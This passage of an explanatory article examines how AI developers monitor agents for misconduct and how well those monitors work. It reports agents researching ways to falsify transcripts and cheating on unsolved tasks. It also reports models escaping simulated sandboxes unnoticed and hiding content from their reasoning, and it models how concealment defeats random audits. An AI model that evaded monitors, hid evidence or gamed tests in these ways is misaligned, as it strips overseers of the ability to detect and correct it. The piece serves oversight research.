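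One remedy is to use a monitor from another developer, though companies may be unwilling to share internal transcripts. OpenAI limited even METR's quotations from the agents' reasoning, for intellectual property reasons. Another remedy is to use one of the developer's own older or smaller models. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor gets better at watching a strong agent when it has more computing time, and improves faster if it can read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped. A developer therefore doesn't have to rely on its newest model to check itself. But a smaller model from the same company may still share some of the newer one's habits, and nobody appears to have measured how many.

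### Agents that adapt to being watched

Attackers also adapt to security tools, so this difference is one of degree. For example, they change their phishing emails when filters start blocking them. But the security trials did not measure this adaptation, because their emails and staged incidents stayed the same whatever the AI did.

Agents in the Hugging Face incident believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers. METR found that they responded by extensively researching ways to falsify those transcripts. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check.

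UK AISI has also measured how well recent models can evade a monitor. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, describes a test in which models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32% of attempts.

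These numbers are closer to a worst case than to everyday risk. Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

Monitors that read the agent's reasoning have an advantage, but that reasoning may come to contain less of what matters. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no data on how often they leave content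 out without instructions. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Economists have long studied people who hide their offences from inspectors. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, apply that work to AI agents. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and misconduct, and also decides how much effort to put into concealment. In simplified form, random audits deter misconduct if, for every method of concealment open to the agent,

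a ≥ (g − k) / (d × S)

Here a is the share of runs that the developer audits, g is what the agent gains from misconduct, and k is what it gives up to conceal the misconduct. S is the penalty for getting caught, and d is the chance that an audit finds the evidence despite the concealment.

Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 1,000. If the agent can't hide anything, auditing 1% of runs is enough to deter it. If it can spend 4 to reduce the chance that an audit finds the evidence to 10%, the developer has to audit 6%. If it can spend 4 to erase the evidence completely, an audit will never find it, and no penalty or amount of auditing will deter the agent.

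The same model gives another reason to distrust alert counts. More auditing deters some misconduct, but it also leads the agents that still misbehave to hide it better. A developer might double its audits from 10% to 20% of runs, while better concealment cuts the chance that an audit finds the evidence from 80% to 30%. The share of remaining offenders it catches would then fall from 8% to 6%, and the drop in alerts would look like better behaviour.

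Unlike a SOC, which can't control what an attacker gains from a break-in, a developer writes the objective on which it trains an agent, including any penalties and any credit for stopping. Gans and Holden argue that the objective was a large part of what went wrong in July. The agents faced many tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Stopping earned nothing, and the worst they expected from cheating was to lose credit for the task, so trying to cheat was never worse than giving up. Credit for stopping honestly would change that. The argument depends on agents responding to penalties roughly as Gans and Holden's model predicts, and they acknowledge that a penalty on paper may not change which action an agent prefers.

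### What one miss costs

A missed phishing email can give an attacker a way into a whole organisation, but the attacker then has to do more things that may set off alarms, as happened in the Illinois break-in. Some AI misconduct offers repeated chances of the same kind. The agent that started the main message board in July posted its first message on the evening of the 8th, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each agent's record, and its errors were independent, it would have flagged at least one of 50 with a probability of

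1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%

If the records all looked harmless to the monitor for the same reason, the probability would be closer to 10%. Shared errors matter most when many similar agents do the same thing, as in this case.

Other misconduct may offer only one chance to catch it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a misaligned model running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tampering with the training of its successor. If the company then used that successor as a monitor, one miss could lead to many more. A monitor that catches thousands of faked test results could have high average recall and still miss the one record that mattered most. Counting all attacks equally, as the phishing trial did, would hide the most important failures in AI oversight.

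The size of the possible loss also weakens the complaint about false alarms. In the illustration, checking every flag at the 1% rate takes about 85 hours for each serious case found. A company should pay for the checking if it expects one undetected case to do more harm than losing two weeks of an employee's time. This assumes that a reviewer can recognise serious misconduct in five minutes, which is more plausible if the monitor quotes the suspicious passage than if the reviewer has to search a transcript as long as several novels.

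Catching a case late can be nearly as bad as missing it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that much of the monitoring inside AI companies is "offline", meaning that the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. Even when a flag is correct, the company may learn of the problem only after it has happened.

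### Independent tests of monitors

Microsoft published its analysts' recall along with its headline figure, but according to GovAI, outsiders can't yet judge how well AI companies' offline monitoring works overall. Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published anything about theirs. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person.

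The missing steps could make a large difference. If a monitor flags 98% of attacks, a second AI keeps 80% of those flags, and people recognise 88% of the attacks that reach them, as analysts did in the phishing trial, the whole system catches 69%. GovAI asks companies to publish what share of their AI activity they monitor in each type of use, how many synthetic attacks reach human reviewers, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It adds that these figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

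Any figures the companies published would still be self-reported. Outside testers have found gaps in OpenAI's earlier monitoring, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the testers have not verified the company's fixes.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, an approach based partly on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. For monitoring, monika_j and Hobbhahn list six claims about detection that evaluators should test. They leave aside sandboxes and other ways of limiting damage, and focus on whether the company would notice an agent that got around its monitors and would disclose the incident properly.

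Evaluators with that access could do what no outsider can: plant misconduct in ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers, then follow each case from the first flag to the final human decision. This would come closer than any existing study to a trial of the whole system, including the people in it. Catching all of about 60 planted cases would indicate recall above 95% for that kind of misconduct. The evaluators would also have to vary the kind of misconduct, because UK AISI's results depended heavily on it.

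The first attempt is more modest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to undermine their developer's control, examine whether training encourages such attempts, and ask whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable. The last question is relevant to monitors, but the plan does not include measuring the recall of OpenAI's whole system. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of a favourable result will be able to learn what the evaluators could not see.

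Evaluators who depend on a company for access also have a reason to soften their criticism of it. METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident beyond the free computing. Even so, it says it was aware that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would ease that pressure, because a company could not respond to a harsh report by refusing further access.
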